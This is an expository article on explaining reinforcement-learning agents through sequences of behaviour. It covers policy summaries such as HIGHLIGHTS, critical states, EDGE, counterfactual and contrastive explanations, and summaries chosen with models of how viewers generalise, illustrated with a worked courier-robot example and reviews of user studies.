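# Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent through sequences of its behaviour: summaries, counterfactual sequences and contrastive explanations

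## What it means to explain a policy by sequences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Over many rounds, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games, control robots and plan medical treatment. The learned behaviour is usually stored in a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's parameters why the agent acts as it does or what it will do next. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain and predict the agent's behaviour.

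Many methods explain one decision at a time. A saliency map, for instance, is a heat map over the agent's input image that marks the pixels that most influenced its choice of action. Other methods show sequences of behaviour: what the agent does over several steps, what it would do in other situations, or what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of sets of states and actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything from the past that matters for the future.

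A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may fix one action per state or assign probabilities to several. When the agent follows its policy it produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and the actions taken in them, and a complete run from start to end is an episode. The return adds up the rewards. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, write the return from time step t onwards as

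Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

up to the last reward of the episode. With γ below 1, late rewards count for less than early ones. With γ equal to 1, the return is a plain sum.

Chance can enter through the environment and through the policy, so the same agent can start twice from the same state and end with different returns. Value functions average over this chance. The value V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Each Q-value depends on the values of the states that come next:

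Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and R(s, a) is the average immediate reward. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best possible policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

### A courier robot with two routes

We can illustrate these definitions with a courier robot that stands at a junction S and has to reach a goal. Each action reduces the return by 1 unless stated otherwise. Reaching the goal adds 10, falling subtracts 10, and both end the episode. There is no discounting.

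At S the robot can choose "Long", which leads to L1, the first of two places in a dry corridor, or "Short", which leads to a wet corridor, W. "Forward" takes the robot from L1 to L2, and from L2 to the goal. "Wait" leaves it where it is, at a cost of 1. In W the robot can drive "Fast", with the usual cost and a 0.20 probability of falling, or "Slow", with a cost of 3 and a 0.05 probability of falling. If it doesn't fall, it reaches the goal.

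We can calculate each action's Q-value by working backwards from the goal, assuming that the robot acts optimally after that action.

| State | Action | Calculation | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Forward | −1 + 10 | 9 |
| L2 | Wait | −1 + 9 | 8 |
| L1 | Forward | −1 + 9 | 8 |
| L1 | Wait | −1 + 8 | 7 |
| W | Slow | −3 + 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 | 6 |
| W | Fast | −1 + 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 10 | 5 |
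| S | Long | −1 + 8 | 7 |
| S | Short | −1 + 6 | 5 |

The robot's policy is therefore Long at S, Forward at L1 and L2, and Slow at W. Starting from S, the robot always follows the same trajectory, Long, Forward, Forward, with a return of 7. It never enters the wet corridor, so someone who watches it for a hundred episodes learns nothing about how it drives on a wet floor, even though its policy covers that case.

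### Why one decision is often too small a unit

Suppose someone asks why the robot chose Long at S. The immediate rewards don't explain the choice, because Long and Short both give −1. The Q-values do differ, at 7 for Long and 5 for Short, but each summarises a forecast of everything that comes later. Understanding a Q-value therefore requires looking at the actions the robot would take afterwards. Short is worth 5 only because the robot would drive Slow at W. If it drove Fast there, Short would be worth −1 + 5 = 4.

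Gajcin and Dusparic trace the difficulty to a difference between reinforcement learning and supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples to predict labels for new inputs. A supervised model makes one-step predictions on inputs assumed to be independent of one another, and the input and the model's parameters are enough to explain a prediction. A reinforcement-learning agent, however, reaches a state only through earlier states and actions, and the reasons for its current action may lie in the past or the future.

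One example is a grid world, a board of squares on which an agent must pick up a key of any colour and open the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, and stepping on them brings a large penalty with a small probability. A user asks why the agent moved right. The answer could be that it picked up the blue key some steps ago, that it is heading for the blue lock, or that it puts speed before safety and so accepts the risk of the ice. The first answer makes the weakest case for explaining by sequences. Under the Markov assumption, the current state already records which key the agent holds, so an explanation based on that state alone could mention the key, though not how the agent got it. The route to the lock and the safer route the agent did not take are harder to find in any single state.

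In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) use the example of a self-driving car to argue for explaining longer stretches of behaviour. They argue that it is more informative to know why the car took one route rather than another than why it braked at a single intersection. That surely depends on who is asking, because an investigator looking into a collision at the intersection wants to know why the car braked.

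Evidence on which explanations people prefer is thin. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) showed 82 participants pairs of sample explanations for an agent that had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. The participants picked the explanation in each pair that helped them more, then named the properties that had guided their choice. They favoured explanations that dealt with the agent's strategy and gave ample information. The researchers note that the best next action was mostly obvious in such a simple task, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The survey also recorded only preferences, and people can prefer an explanation that does not improve their understanding of the agent.

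### What people ask about a course of action

A policy summary shows how an agent behaves in general, using a short set of trajectories, a graph or a text. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) stress that such a summary helps people anticipate what an agent will do, whereas most explanations justify a decision already taken. A surgeon may need to know a surgical robot's strengths and weaknesses before working with it, and a buyer may have to choose between several systems or decide how much autonomy to grant one. In medicine, an explanation of a single decision would give the agent's reasons for prescribing a certain drug to a certain patient, while a summary would show which treatment the agent would assign for each of a range of patients' conditions.

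Two clips are enough for the courier. One shows the ordinary run through the dry corridor, and the other starts in W and shows the robot driving Slow. Together they cover all four states in which the robot has a choice. A few clips can't cover the states of a self-driving car, which combine speed, weather, road conditions, distances and much other sensor data. A person or an algorithm has to select what the viewer sees, and the value of the summary depends on that selection.

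**What could have gone differently in this episode?** This question concerns a run that has already happened, often one that ended badly. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) describes how to find an alternative sequence that differs from the observed one in at most k actions and could have led to a better outcome. Earlier research had mostly treated one-step problems, such as how far a loan applicant would have to reduce her credit card debt to become likely enough to repay. In the paper's own example, a physician takes a series of actions to treat a patient whose prognosis does not improve. Changing one early action can change the patient's condition at every later step, so the physician cannot judge the actions separately. The decision-maker need not be a trained agent, as this example shows, and the alternative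 sequence explains the outcome of the process.

Suppose an operator steers the courier by hand and takes Short, then Fast, and the robot falls, for a return of −1 − 1 − 10 = −12. The operator wants to know whether the robot would have stayed upright if driven Slow. The MDP gives a probability of 0.95 for a fresh attempt, but the robot slipped in this run, and we may be able to learn something about the floor from that. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that transition probabilities alone do not determine what would have happened in a particular past run. They add a structural causal model, which lets them infer the chance factors of that run and reuse them.

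In a contrastive question, the user asks why the agent took one course of action rather than an alternative the user names. The agent's actual course is called the fact and the alternative is called the foil. In an example from van der Waa and colleagues, a user wants to know why the agent goes up and then right, rather than right as far as the wall and then up. Their method simulates both courses and reports how the consequences differ.

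A user might ask why the courier robot takes Long rather than Short and then Fast. Long always returns 7, while Short and then Fast returns 4 on average. A single simulated run of the user's alternative could easily mislead, because in four cases out of five the robot gets through the wet corridor at speed and ends with −1 − 1 + 10 = 8, which is more than Long returns. The agent chooses Long because the fifth case returns −12, so an adequate explanation has to convey this risk as well as the most likely sequence of events.

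Questions about alternatives can also cover a stretch of time. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system in which a user can ask what would happen if the agent kept taking a different action over an interval, or if it behaved more aggressively or more conservatively. The foil in the 2018 method of van der Waa and colleagues could already be a rule for several consecutive moves, so the paper is too sweeping when it presents its system as a step beyond earlier research limited to simple actions.

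### Local and global explanations

Researchers commonly sort explanations by scope. Huber, Weitz and colleagues, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, define a local explanation as one that deals with a specific decision, and a global explanation as one that describes the overall policy, meaning the actions the agent takes in different regions of the state space. A saliency map can show what information the agent attends to in one situation, but not how it behaves elsewhere. Demonstrations from many situations convey the overall strategy without showing what information the agent used in any of them.

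Sequоnces do not fit neatly into the division between local and global explanations. A counterfactual sequence may span dozens of decisions within a single episode, so it covers more than a local explanation, as Huber and colleagues define it, and much less than a global one. A contrastive explanation can be local or global, depending on whether the user asks about one action or a whole policy.

Policy summaries count as global explanations, but many consist of particular clips from which the viewer has to generalise. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues object in *From Actions to Words* that such curated demonstrations expose local behaviours and offer limited insight into the agent's global strategy. For example, the courier robot drives Slow in W because Slow is slightly better than Fast there. Slow lowers the probability of a fall by 0.15, and falling instead of reaching the goal makes a difference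 of 20, so the gain is 0.15 × 20 = 3, against an extra penalty of 2. If the penalty for a fall were 2 instead of 10, the gain would shrink to 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 and the robot would drive Fast. A viewer who sees an accurate clip of the robot driving Slow in W could therefore think it is cautious in general and draw the wrong conclusion about a slightly different corridor.

### Where sequences stand in the field

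*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers up to 2024 and sorts them by how they explain and whether they explain the agent's policy, a particular sequence of interactions with the environment, or a particular action. Saulières counts 176 works on policies, 90 on actions and only 13 on sequences. Of those 13, six compare the observed sequence with a counterfactual one, four pick out the most important elements of a sequence, and three make the states, actions or dynamics of the task easier to read.

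In an earlier survey with the same main title, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) distinguished explanations of the immediate context of an action, of the learning process and the MDP, and of long-term behaviour. They had no category for explanations of sequences. They placed EDGE, which identifies which time steps of an episode contributed to its final reward, in the second group, whereas Saulières lists it among the explanations of sequences.

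Saulières suspects that so few methods explain sequences because of the influence of research on classifiers, models that assign inputs to categories, where nearly all methods explain either one decision or the whole model. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since a classifier has no episodes to explain.

The figure of 13 also understates how often researchers explain *by means of* sequences, because Saulières classifies works by what they explain. Another 13 works, classified under policy, summarise a policy through sequences of states and actions. Five works explain an action by the sequence it leads to. One method, by Amitai, Septon and Amir, belongs to both of these groups. It shows the user what would have followed if the agent had taken a different action in a given state. The three groups together contain 30 works, counting this method once.

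## Summaries of the moments where most is at stake

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) proposes showing the moments at which the choice of action makes the biggest difference to the agent's later rewards. Playing a recording from the start until the viewer runs out of time is the simplest way to show how an agent behaves, but most of the recording may be routine, such as an hour of a self-driving car standing in traffic. Clips cut at random have the same drawback, because routine situations come up most often.

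### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

HIGHLIGHTS gives each state that the agent passes through a score, its state importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and the minimum run over the actions available in s. A driver who could just as well take the next turning is in an unimportant state, while a driver about to miss a motorway exit is in an important one. The score is older than policy summaries. Saulières traces it to work by Clouse from 1996, and other researchers had used it to choose the moments at which one agent should advise another that is still learning.

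The algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and keeps the most recent states and actions in memory. At each step it calculates the importance of the current state. It adds a clip of that state if the summary holds fewer than k clips. Once the summary is full, it adds a clip only if the new state is more important than the lowest-scoring state in the summary, whose clip it replaces. The algorithm waits a few steps before saving each clip, so the viewer sees what happened before and after the important state. It then skips some states to keep clips from overlapping. In the experiments, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations per summary. Each summary had five clips at least 50 states apart, and each clip had 40 states, ten of them after the important state.

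In the courier robot example from the previous section, Long is worth 7 and Short is worth 5 at the junction S, so S scores 2. In the dry corridor, L1 scores 8 − 7 = 1 and L2 scores 9 − 8 = 1. With a budget of one clip, S enters the empty summary and neither L1 nor L2 can displace it. The viewer sees the robot choose Long and, if the clip is long enough, drive down the dry corridor. The viewer never sees the wet corridor, because the robot never goes there.

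The gap between clips can make the algorithm skip a high-scoring place that comes soon after a lower-scoring one. Suppose the courier started one step before the junction, in a place that scores 1. The algorithm would add this place to the empty summary and then skip the junction, although the junction scores higher. It could correct this only in a later simulation, if the gap had run out by the time the courier reached the junction again.

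### Five versions of the same scene

The most important states in a game may all be narrow escapes from a ghost, and a viewer learns little more from five such clips than from one. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that also considers how similar states are. It needs a measure of distance between states, such as the Euclidean distance between their feature lists. The algorithm compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that state if the new one is more important. A less important state can therefore stay in the summary as long as no similar state scores higher.

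HIGHLIGHTS-DIV protects variety that is already in the summary, but whether variety gets in depends on the order in which the robot reaches the states. Suppose the courier's building has a second junction, S′, that looks much like S and scores 1.5, and some episodes start in the wet corridor W, which scores 6 − 5 = 1. With room for two clips, HIGHLIGHTS ends up with the two junctions. If HIGHLIGHTS-DIV already holds S and W when the robot reaches S′, it compares S′ with S, rejects S′ and keeps W. But if the robot reaches both junctions first, they fill the summary, and W's score is too low to displace either.

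Huber and colleagues later used a version that avoids this. They recorded 10,000 steps of play, ranked the states using their Q-values and went down the list, skipping any state too similar to one already chosen or to the steps around it. In the courier's building, this procedure would choose S, reject S′ and choose W. They measured the distances between pairs of states in a random sample of 1,000 and counted two states as too similar if their distance fell within the lowest three per cent. With this threshold, they saw no obvious duplicates. They compared raw screen images, which is a crude measure because the image looks almost the same whether a ghost is one step or three steps from the player.

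### What viewers learned about Pac-Man agents

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. The player eats pellets in a maze and runs from ghosts, but can eat the ghosts for a short time after swallowing a power pellet. The three agents scored an average of 2,262 points after 200 games of training, 2,732 after 400, and 3,826 after 2,000. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the game score hidden, and chose the agent they wanted to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them ten cents.

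In the first experiment, 40 people judged every pair of agents with three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, clips from the start of play, and random clips. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the comparison between the 400-game and the 2,000-game agent. People struggled to tell the two weaker agents apart with any summary. They could easily tell the best agent from the worst with HIGHLIGHTS or random clips, but often got this pair wrong with the opening clips. Amir and Amir think this is because the best agent took more risks early on, and several participants wrote that it looked reckless.

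A second experiment with 48 people added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. With it, the odds of choosing correctly between the two weaker agents were 4.2 times as high as with plain HIGHLIGHTS, but the other pairs showed no significant difference. Participants often explained their choice by citing a clip in which a ghost caught the 200-game agent, or one in which the 400-game agent ate ghosts. Random clips did worse than either algorithm.

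These are good results for a simple rule, but the task only required people to rank agents. Some participants picked the better player because more of the board was empty in its clips, which they could do without being able to predict its next move. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. When people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, HIGHLIGHTS made them more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

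HIGHLIGHTS has since become a baseline for newer methods, including the one that Admoni and colleagues tested on people. But it summarises each agent separately, and *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability can produce similar summaries if they act alike in the important states.

### When the Q-values mislead

The importance score depends on the agent's own estimates of what its actions are worth (its Q-values). An agent that has not learned to respond to red lights assigns similar Q-values to braking and driving on, so states with red lights score low and are left out of the summary. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a weak agent may not recognise the states that people consider important, and suggest combining the scores of several agents.

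Using the lowest Q-value causes a separate problem, which Huber and colleagues met when they applied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to deep neural networks playing the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man. This version has nine actions instead of four, and some, such as "left" and "up-left", do the same thing in many places. Two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions. An agent learns little about an action it rarely tries, so the Q-value of that action may be arbitrarily low. The researchers therefore subtracted the second-highest Q-value, instead of the lowest, from the highest.

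Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compared the highest Q-value with the average. They call a state critical if the difference exceeds a chosen threshold, which means that acting at random there would be much worse than acting well. With four actions, the three scores can disagree considerably:

| Q-values of the four actions | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second-best |
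|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 8, 0, 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 8, 8, 8, 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 8, 7, 7, 7 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The original score treats a state with one way out (8, 0, 0, 0) like a state with one mistake to avoid (8, 8, 8, 0). The score that uses the average distinguishes them. The second-best score works well for a state with one way out but misses a state with two. For example, if the player can escape a ghost by going left or up-left and every other move is fatal, the score is zero. This score was adopted because actions overlap, but that overlap also produces such ties.

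Huang and colleagues also give a definition without Q-values, in which a state is critical if the policy has low entropy there, meaning that it puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. This works only for an agent that acts randomly when little is at stake. Ordinary training can produce a policy that picks one fixed action everywhere, which would make every state critical. They therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for acting randomly as well as for doing the task. Even so, they found the Q-values more reliable in practice.

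They also used the score to let people check the agent's judgement, since it reflects the agent's own estimates. A person who knows the task looks through the states that the agent treats as critical. If a self-driving car's list includes an empty pedestrian crossing or lacks red lights, the person may decide not to ride in it. To test whether people notice such errors, the researchers showed 72 participants sets of critical states from Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They constructed the sets by hand, with at most one error in each, and told a comparison group only that the policy won 95% of its games. People who saw the paddle move the wrong way in a critical state trusted the policy much less, but a missing or superfluous critical state did not significantly lower trust ratings. This is a problem for the method, because users would have to notice a missing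 state to discover that the agent has overlooked a danger.

Huang and colleagues had better results in a driving experiment with 60 people. They recorded 10,000 time steps from each of two trained policies, sorted the most critical tenth into ten clusters and showed some participants the most critical state from each cluster. The clustering also kept out near-duplicates. Other participants watched a minute of driving or saw random states. All then said whether they would take control in various traffic situations. Those who had seen critical states chose to take over from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one, while the others did not make this distinction. But the critical-state group was also more willing overall to leave either policy in charge across seven critical situations, and the worse policy was known to fail in at least two of these. The better policy's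 advantage in trust ratings was not statistically significant.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, do without the agent's Q-values and its policy network. They collect many episodes and train a second model to predict the final reward of each. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, encodes the states and actions. A Gaussian process, a statistical model based on similarities between its inputs, then relates the steps to one another and the episodes to one another. Its output is one number fₜ for each time step, and a linear regression turns these numbers into a prediction of the final reward y:

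y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise.

The weight wₜ indicates how important step t is. In the basic version, all episodes share the same weights, so a step's importance depends on its position in the episode, such as being the fortieth step. This makes sense only if episodes unfold in similar ways. The researchers describe two ways to adapt the result to a single episode. One adds steps that correlate strongly with the important ones, and the other uses another network to set the weights.

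To check that the steps mattered, the researchers forced agents to act at random at 30 steps that EDGE had marked as important across many winning episodes. In Pong, this lowered the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points for steps chosen by four alternative methods. In two games with simulated robots, EDGE was only slightly ahead of the best alternative. The researchers also tried to repair losing policies by searching for better actions at the important steps, which raised win rates by one to three points.

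EDGE measures something different from HIGHLIGHTS, because a step can predict an episode's result even when the agent's choice of action makes no difference. In a losing game of Pong, EDGE marks the last few steps, when the agent misses the ball. Once the ball is out of reach, all actions are equally useless and their Q-values should be the same, so HIGHLIGHTS would select an earlier moment, when the paddle could still have reached the ball. EDGE also needs episodes with different results, so it can't identify important steps from the courier's ordinary episodes, which all return 7.

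### Extreme moments and ordinary ones

A collection of high-stakes moments may give the viewer no idea of what the agent does most of the time. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore select moments in several other ways. They count how often the agent visits each state and show frequent or infrequent ones. They also measure how evenly the agent has spread its choices over the actions in a state:

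evenness = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N,

where p(a) is the share of visits on which the agent chose action a, and N is the number of actions. The result is 0 if the agent always did the same thing and 1 if it chose all actions equally often. A high value can point to a situation that the agent found hard to learn.

Other clips show local minima and maxima of value. A state is a local minimum if no state that can follow it has a lower value, and a local maximum if none has a higher one. On the courier's ordinary run, the value rises from 7 at S to 8 at L1 and 9 at L2. S and L1 are local minima, and L2 is a local maximum because only the end of the episode follows it. A final type of clip follows a likely path from a minimum to a maximum, such as the courier's drive from S to L2, to show how the agent gets out of a difficult situation.

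The researchers tested these selections with Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river by jumping on logs. One of their three agents played well. The second could see cars from too far away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves. The third received a penalty for drowning twice as large as the reward for reaching the other side, and never got across the river. The analysis included the 77 of 82 recruits who took the task seriously enough. Each person saw six of eleven types of summary. In each one, they saw all three agents side by side and said where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice and how good it was.

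No type of summary worked for every agent. Sequeira and Gervasio measured the divergence between people's answers and the agents' real performance, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (entirely different). When people judged where the overcautious agent needed practice, the divergence was 0.75 with clips of infrequent situations alone, 0.16 with frequent ones alone, and 0.04 with half of each. On the same question, it was 0.47 with clips of favourable moments alone and 0.03 with a mixture of favourable and adverse moments. Clips of adverse moments alone made people underestimate the good player.

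The summary with one clip of each kind did poorly, and people were least confident after watching it. People could rank the three agents fairly accurately from a single path that went from a bad situation to a good one. No summary helped much with the agent that feared water. The divergence on where it needed practice never fell below 0.44, because people thought it needed practice everywhere when it mainly had trouble getting onto the logs.

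The study did not include a summary based on the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values, so it doesn't establish that a mixture of frequent and infrequent states beats HIGHLIGHTS. Counting visits was easy because the frog perceived only four features and the same states kept recurring. For an agent that sees raw images, almost every state is new, so the method would need a model of which images count as familiar.

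Clifford and colleagues score whole trajectories instead of single states. They multiply the usual importance of each state by a term that grows as the agent nears its goal, then average over the trajectory:

I(τ) = average over τ of I(s) × |V(s) / V(goal)|.

The courier shows what the extra term does. Suppose the recordings contain the ordinary run through S, L1 and L2, and a run from early in training that went through S and W. Without the extra term, the ordinary run scores (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.33 and the detour scores (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, so the worse route comes first. With the value at L2, 9, standing in for the value of the goal, the scores become

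The ordinary run comes to (2 × 7/9 + 1 × 8/9 + 1 × 9/9)/3 = 1.15, and the detour comes to (2 × 7/9 + 1 × 6/9)/2 = 1.11.

The order is now reversed. The detour's score is the same whether or not the robot falls, because the formula depends on the states along the way, not on the actions or the outcome. The method uses outcomes only afterwards, when it picks the run with the best result from among the top-ranked ones.

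The researchers tested the score on recordings collected throughout training, which mix good and bad runs. In Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing up to a certain height, the choice of score hardly mattered. The five runs ranked highest by the new score took 68.8 steps on average, against 70 for the plain Q-value difference. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land safely, the top five runs under the plain difference all lasted 1,000 steps, the time limit, with an average reward of 117. Under the new score, the top five averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207. The researchers call closeness to the goal essential for this result, which seems too strong, because another variant with no term for the goal reached an average reward of 188. That variant measures how much better the chosen action is than the average action.

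Clifford and colleagues also tested the selected runs by forcing the agent to deviate at each step. In both games, deviations from the run chosen by their method led to worse results, while some deviations from the run chosen by the plain difference led to better ones. Part of this advantage comes from the selection itself, since a run chosen for its excellent outcome leaves little room for improvement.

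The method selects optimal behaviour, which is its stated purpose, but that behaviour may not be typical. Someone who watches the best landing from an entire training history learns that the agent landed well at least once, and may conclude that it usually does. If an agent often hovers, the hovering runs that the new score ranks lower might be more informative. The researchers concede that ranking whole trajectories offers less insight into a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all equally good, and they suggest returning to the few critical states within a run.

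### Adding heat maps to the clips

Huber and colleagues tested whether people understand agents better when the clips come with saliency maps. They trained three Pac-Man agents. One was rewarded with the normal score, one only for eating power pellets, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. They divided 133 people into four groups. Two groups watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and two watched randomly chosen clips. In each pair, one group also saw the saliency map as a green heat map over the game.

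Participants described each agent's strategy and named up to three objects that were most important to that strategy. The researchers had decided beforehand which answers would earn or lose points. For the agent rewarded only for eating power pellets, naming the power pellets or Pac-Man earned a point and naming anything else lost one. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips scored significantly higher, both without heat maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p < 0.001), and were more satisfied with the explanation. They also did better at choosing the stronger of two agents. The heat maps did not significantly affect object-naming scores or satisfaction, although there was some evidence that they helped people recognise what information an agent used.

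The choice of clips clearly mattered more than the heat maps in this study, but that may be due to these particular maps rather than saliency maps in general. The researchers tested the maps by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. The maps changed, which showed that they depended on what the network had learned. But they reflected its last layers poorly, so they could not show well why the agent preferred one action to another. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead combines HIGHLIGHTS clips with a breakdown of the reward into its components.

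### Places the agent never goes

All of these methods select from recordings, which contain only what the agent encountered. This matters most for dangerous places. Suppose the courier's penalty for a fall were 100 instead of 10. In W, Slow would then be worth −3 + 9.5 − 5 = 1.5 and Fast would be worth −1 + 8 − 20 = −13, so W would score 14.5. The junction would score 6.5, because Short would drop to 0.5 while Long stayed at 7. W would be by far the most important state in the building, but the robot would have even more reason to avoid it, so a summary of its ordinary runs would still show the dry corridor.

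Recordings from training can help, because an agent that is still learning tries things it later avoids. Sequeira and Gervasio included training episodes in their statistics, so a place like W could appear as an infrequent situation. However, they took their clips only from episodes after training, to keep exploratory mistakes out of the summary, so the video would not show a state that the trained agent no longer visits.

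A more direct remedy is to start some simulations in W, but with the original penalty of 10, W still would not get into a one-clip summary. The score compares average returns, and those of Slow and Fast are close, so W scores 1, the same as a stretch of dry corridor where the worst the robot can do is waste a step. The agent's Q-values are also likely to be least accurate where it has had little practice. So someone who knows the building would probably have to decide that the wet corridor belongs in the summary, whatever its score. Amir and Amir planned an interface along these lines, which would let people adjust a summary and explore what the agent does in other states.

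## Demonstrations chosen so that a viewer can predict the agent

A clip can score high for state importance even if the viewer learns nothing from it. The courier's choice of Long at the junction has the highest score in the building, but anyone who knows the two routes and their costs would expect it. Another way to build a summary is to model how a person generalises from examples, then select the examples from which that model would best predict what the agent does everywhere else.

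Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write this selection rule as an optimisation problem:

choose T ⊂ D with |T| = k to maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π*).

D contains every state paired with the action the agent takes there, and the summary T consists of k of these pairs. M is a model of the viewer, and π̂(T, M) is the policy that this viewer would reconstruct from the summary. The function ρ measures how similar π̂ is to the agent's real policy π*, for instance by the share of states outside the summary in which the two agree. With 1,000 states and a summary of 12 pairs, there are about 2 × 10²⁷ possible summaries, far too many to check. Algorithms therefore usually build the summary greedily, adding the pair that increases ρ the most at each step.

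### Viewers who copy and viewers who infer

An imitating viewer expects the agent to do what it did in similar states and has no notion of what it wants. Lage and colleagues model this viewer with a network that links similar states more strongly than dissimilar ones. If there are two possible actions, coded 0 and 1, each state in the summary has the score of its known action. Every other state gets the weighted average of the scores of the states around it:

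f(s) = Σ v(s, s′) f(s′) / Σ v(s, s′),

where v(s, s′) is the similarity of s and s′. The model predicts action 1 if the score exceeds 0.5. With more than two actions, it repeats the calculation for each action against all the others.

The other viewer first infers the agent's rewards and then works out which actions would earn the most. Computer scientists call the inference of rewards from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The model assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance travelled or falls, and that only the weights w are unknown. If the agent takes action a in state s, then a must be at least as good as any alternative a′:

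w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0,

where μ(s, a) lists how much of each feature the agent can expect to accumulate, with discounting, if it starts with a and then follows its policy. Each inequality rules out some weights. The selection algorithm adds trajectories until their inequalities imply all those that the complete policy would impose.

The two viewers learn differently from clips of the courier robot. Suppose an IRL viewer knows the building, the probabilities of falling and all the rewards except the penalty F for a fall. In the wet corridor W, Slow is worth 6.5 − 0.05F and Fast is worth 7 − 0.2F. From a clip of the robot driving Slow there, the viewer can infer that F is at least 3.33. The viewer learns nothing about F from a clip of the robot choosing Long at S, because Long is better whatever the penalty. The viewer can also work out that the robot will drive Forward in the dry corridor.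 One clip from W is therefore enough for this viewer to predict all four of the robot's choices.

An imitating viewer who sees only that clip has no basis for predicting the other three. This viewer needs one clip from S, one from W and one from either L1 or L2, since L1 and L2 are both in the dry corridor and resemble each other.

The IRL viewer may need more clips if the building is more varied. Suppose it also has a damp corridor, where driving Fast carries a 0.10 probability of falling and everything else is as in W. With the true penalty of 10, Fast is worth 7 there and Slow is worth 6. The viewer cannot predict this choice from the clip from W alone, because a robot with a penalty above 30 would still choose Slow. The viewer can infer that the penalty is between 3.33 and 30 after also seeing a clip of the robot driving Fast there.

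### Teaching people how a car drives

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, used IRL viewer models to teach people the driving style of a simulated car. Sandy Huang also led the later study of critical states described in the previous section. In the 2017 work, the model viewer starts with a probability for each possible set of reward weights θ and updates it after each demonstration ξ by Bayes' rule:

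P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(ξ₁ | θ) · … · P(ξₙ | θ).

The algorithm selects the traffic situation in which the car's behaviour would most increase the probability of its true weights. It repeats this for up to ten examples and stops early if no further example helps.

A viewer who reasons exactly would reject any weights under which the observed path is not the best possible one. For such a viewer, a single well-chosen example ruled out every set of weights except the true one. People can't judge paths that precisely, so the researchers also modelled viewers who reason approximately. Some reject a set of weights only if the observed path differs from the best path under those weights by more than a threshold. Others lower the probability of those weights as the difference grows. The difference could be in reward, in physical distance between the paths, or in strategy, such as merging ahead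 of another car instead of behind it.

The car drove on a three-lane highway with one other car and could start in any of 21,216 situations. The researchers recruited 191 people and excluded 30 who could not name the car's two possible goals. Each participant saw the examples chosen for one viewer model, then picked the car's path from four options in each of six new situations and rated their confidence. Confidence counted in their favour if they were right and against them if they were wrong.

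People did best with examples chosen using a model of a viewer who compares physical paths and rejects weights beyond a threshold. They scored significantly higher than people whose single example was chosen assuming exact inference (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference. The p-value overstates the evidence for the best model, because the researchers picked it from five models and then tested it on the same data. In a follow-up with 28 more people, its advantage over eight randomly chosen situations was not significant (p = 0.23).

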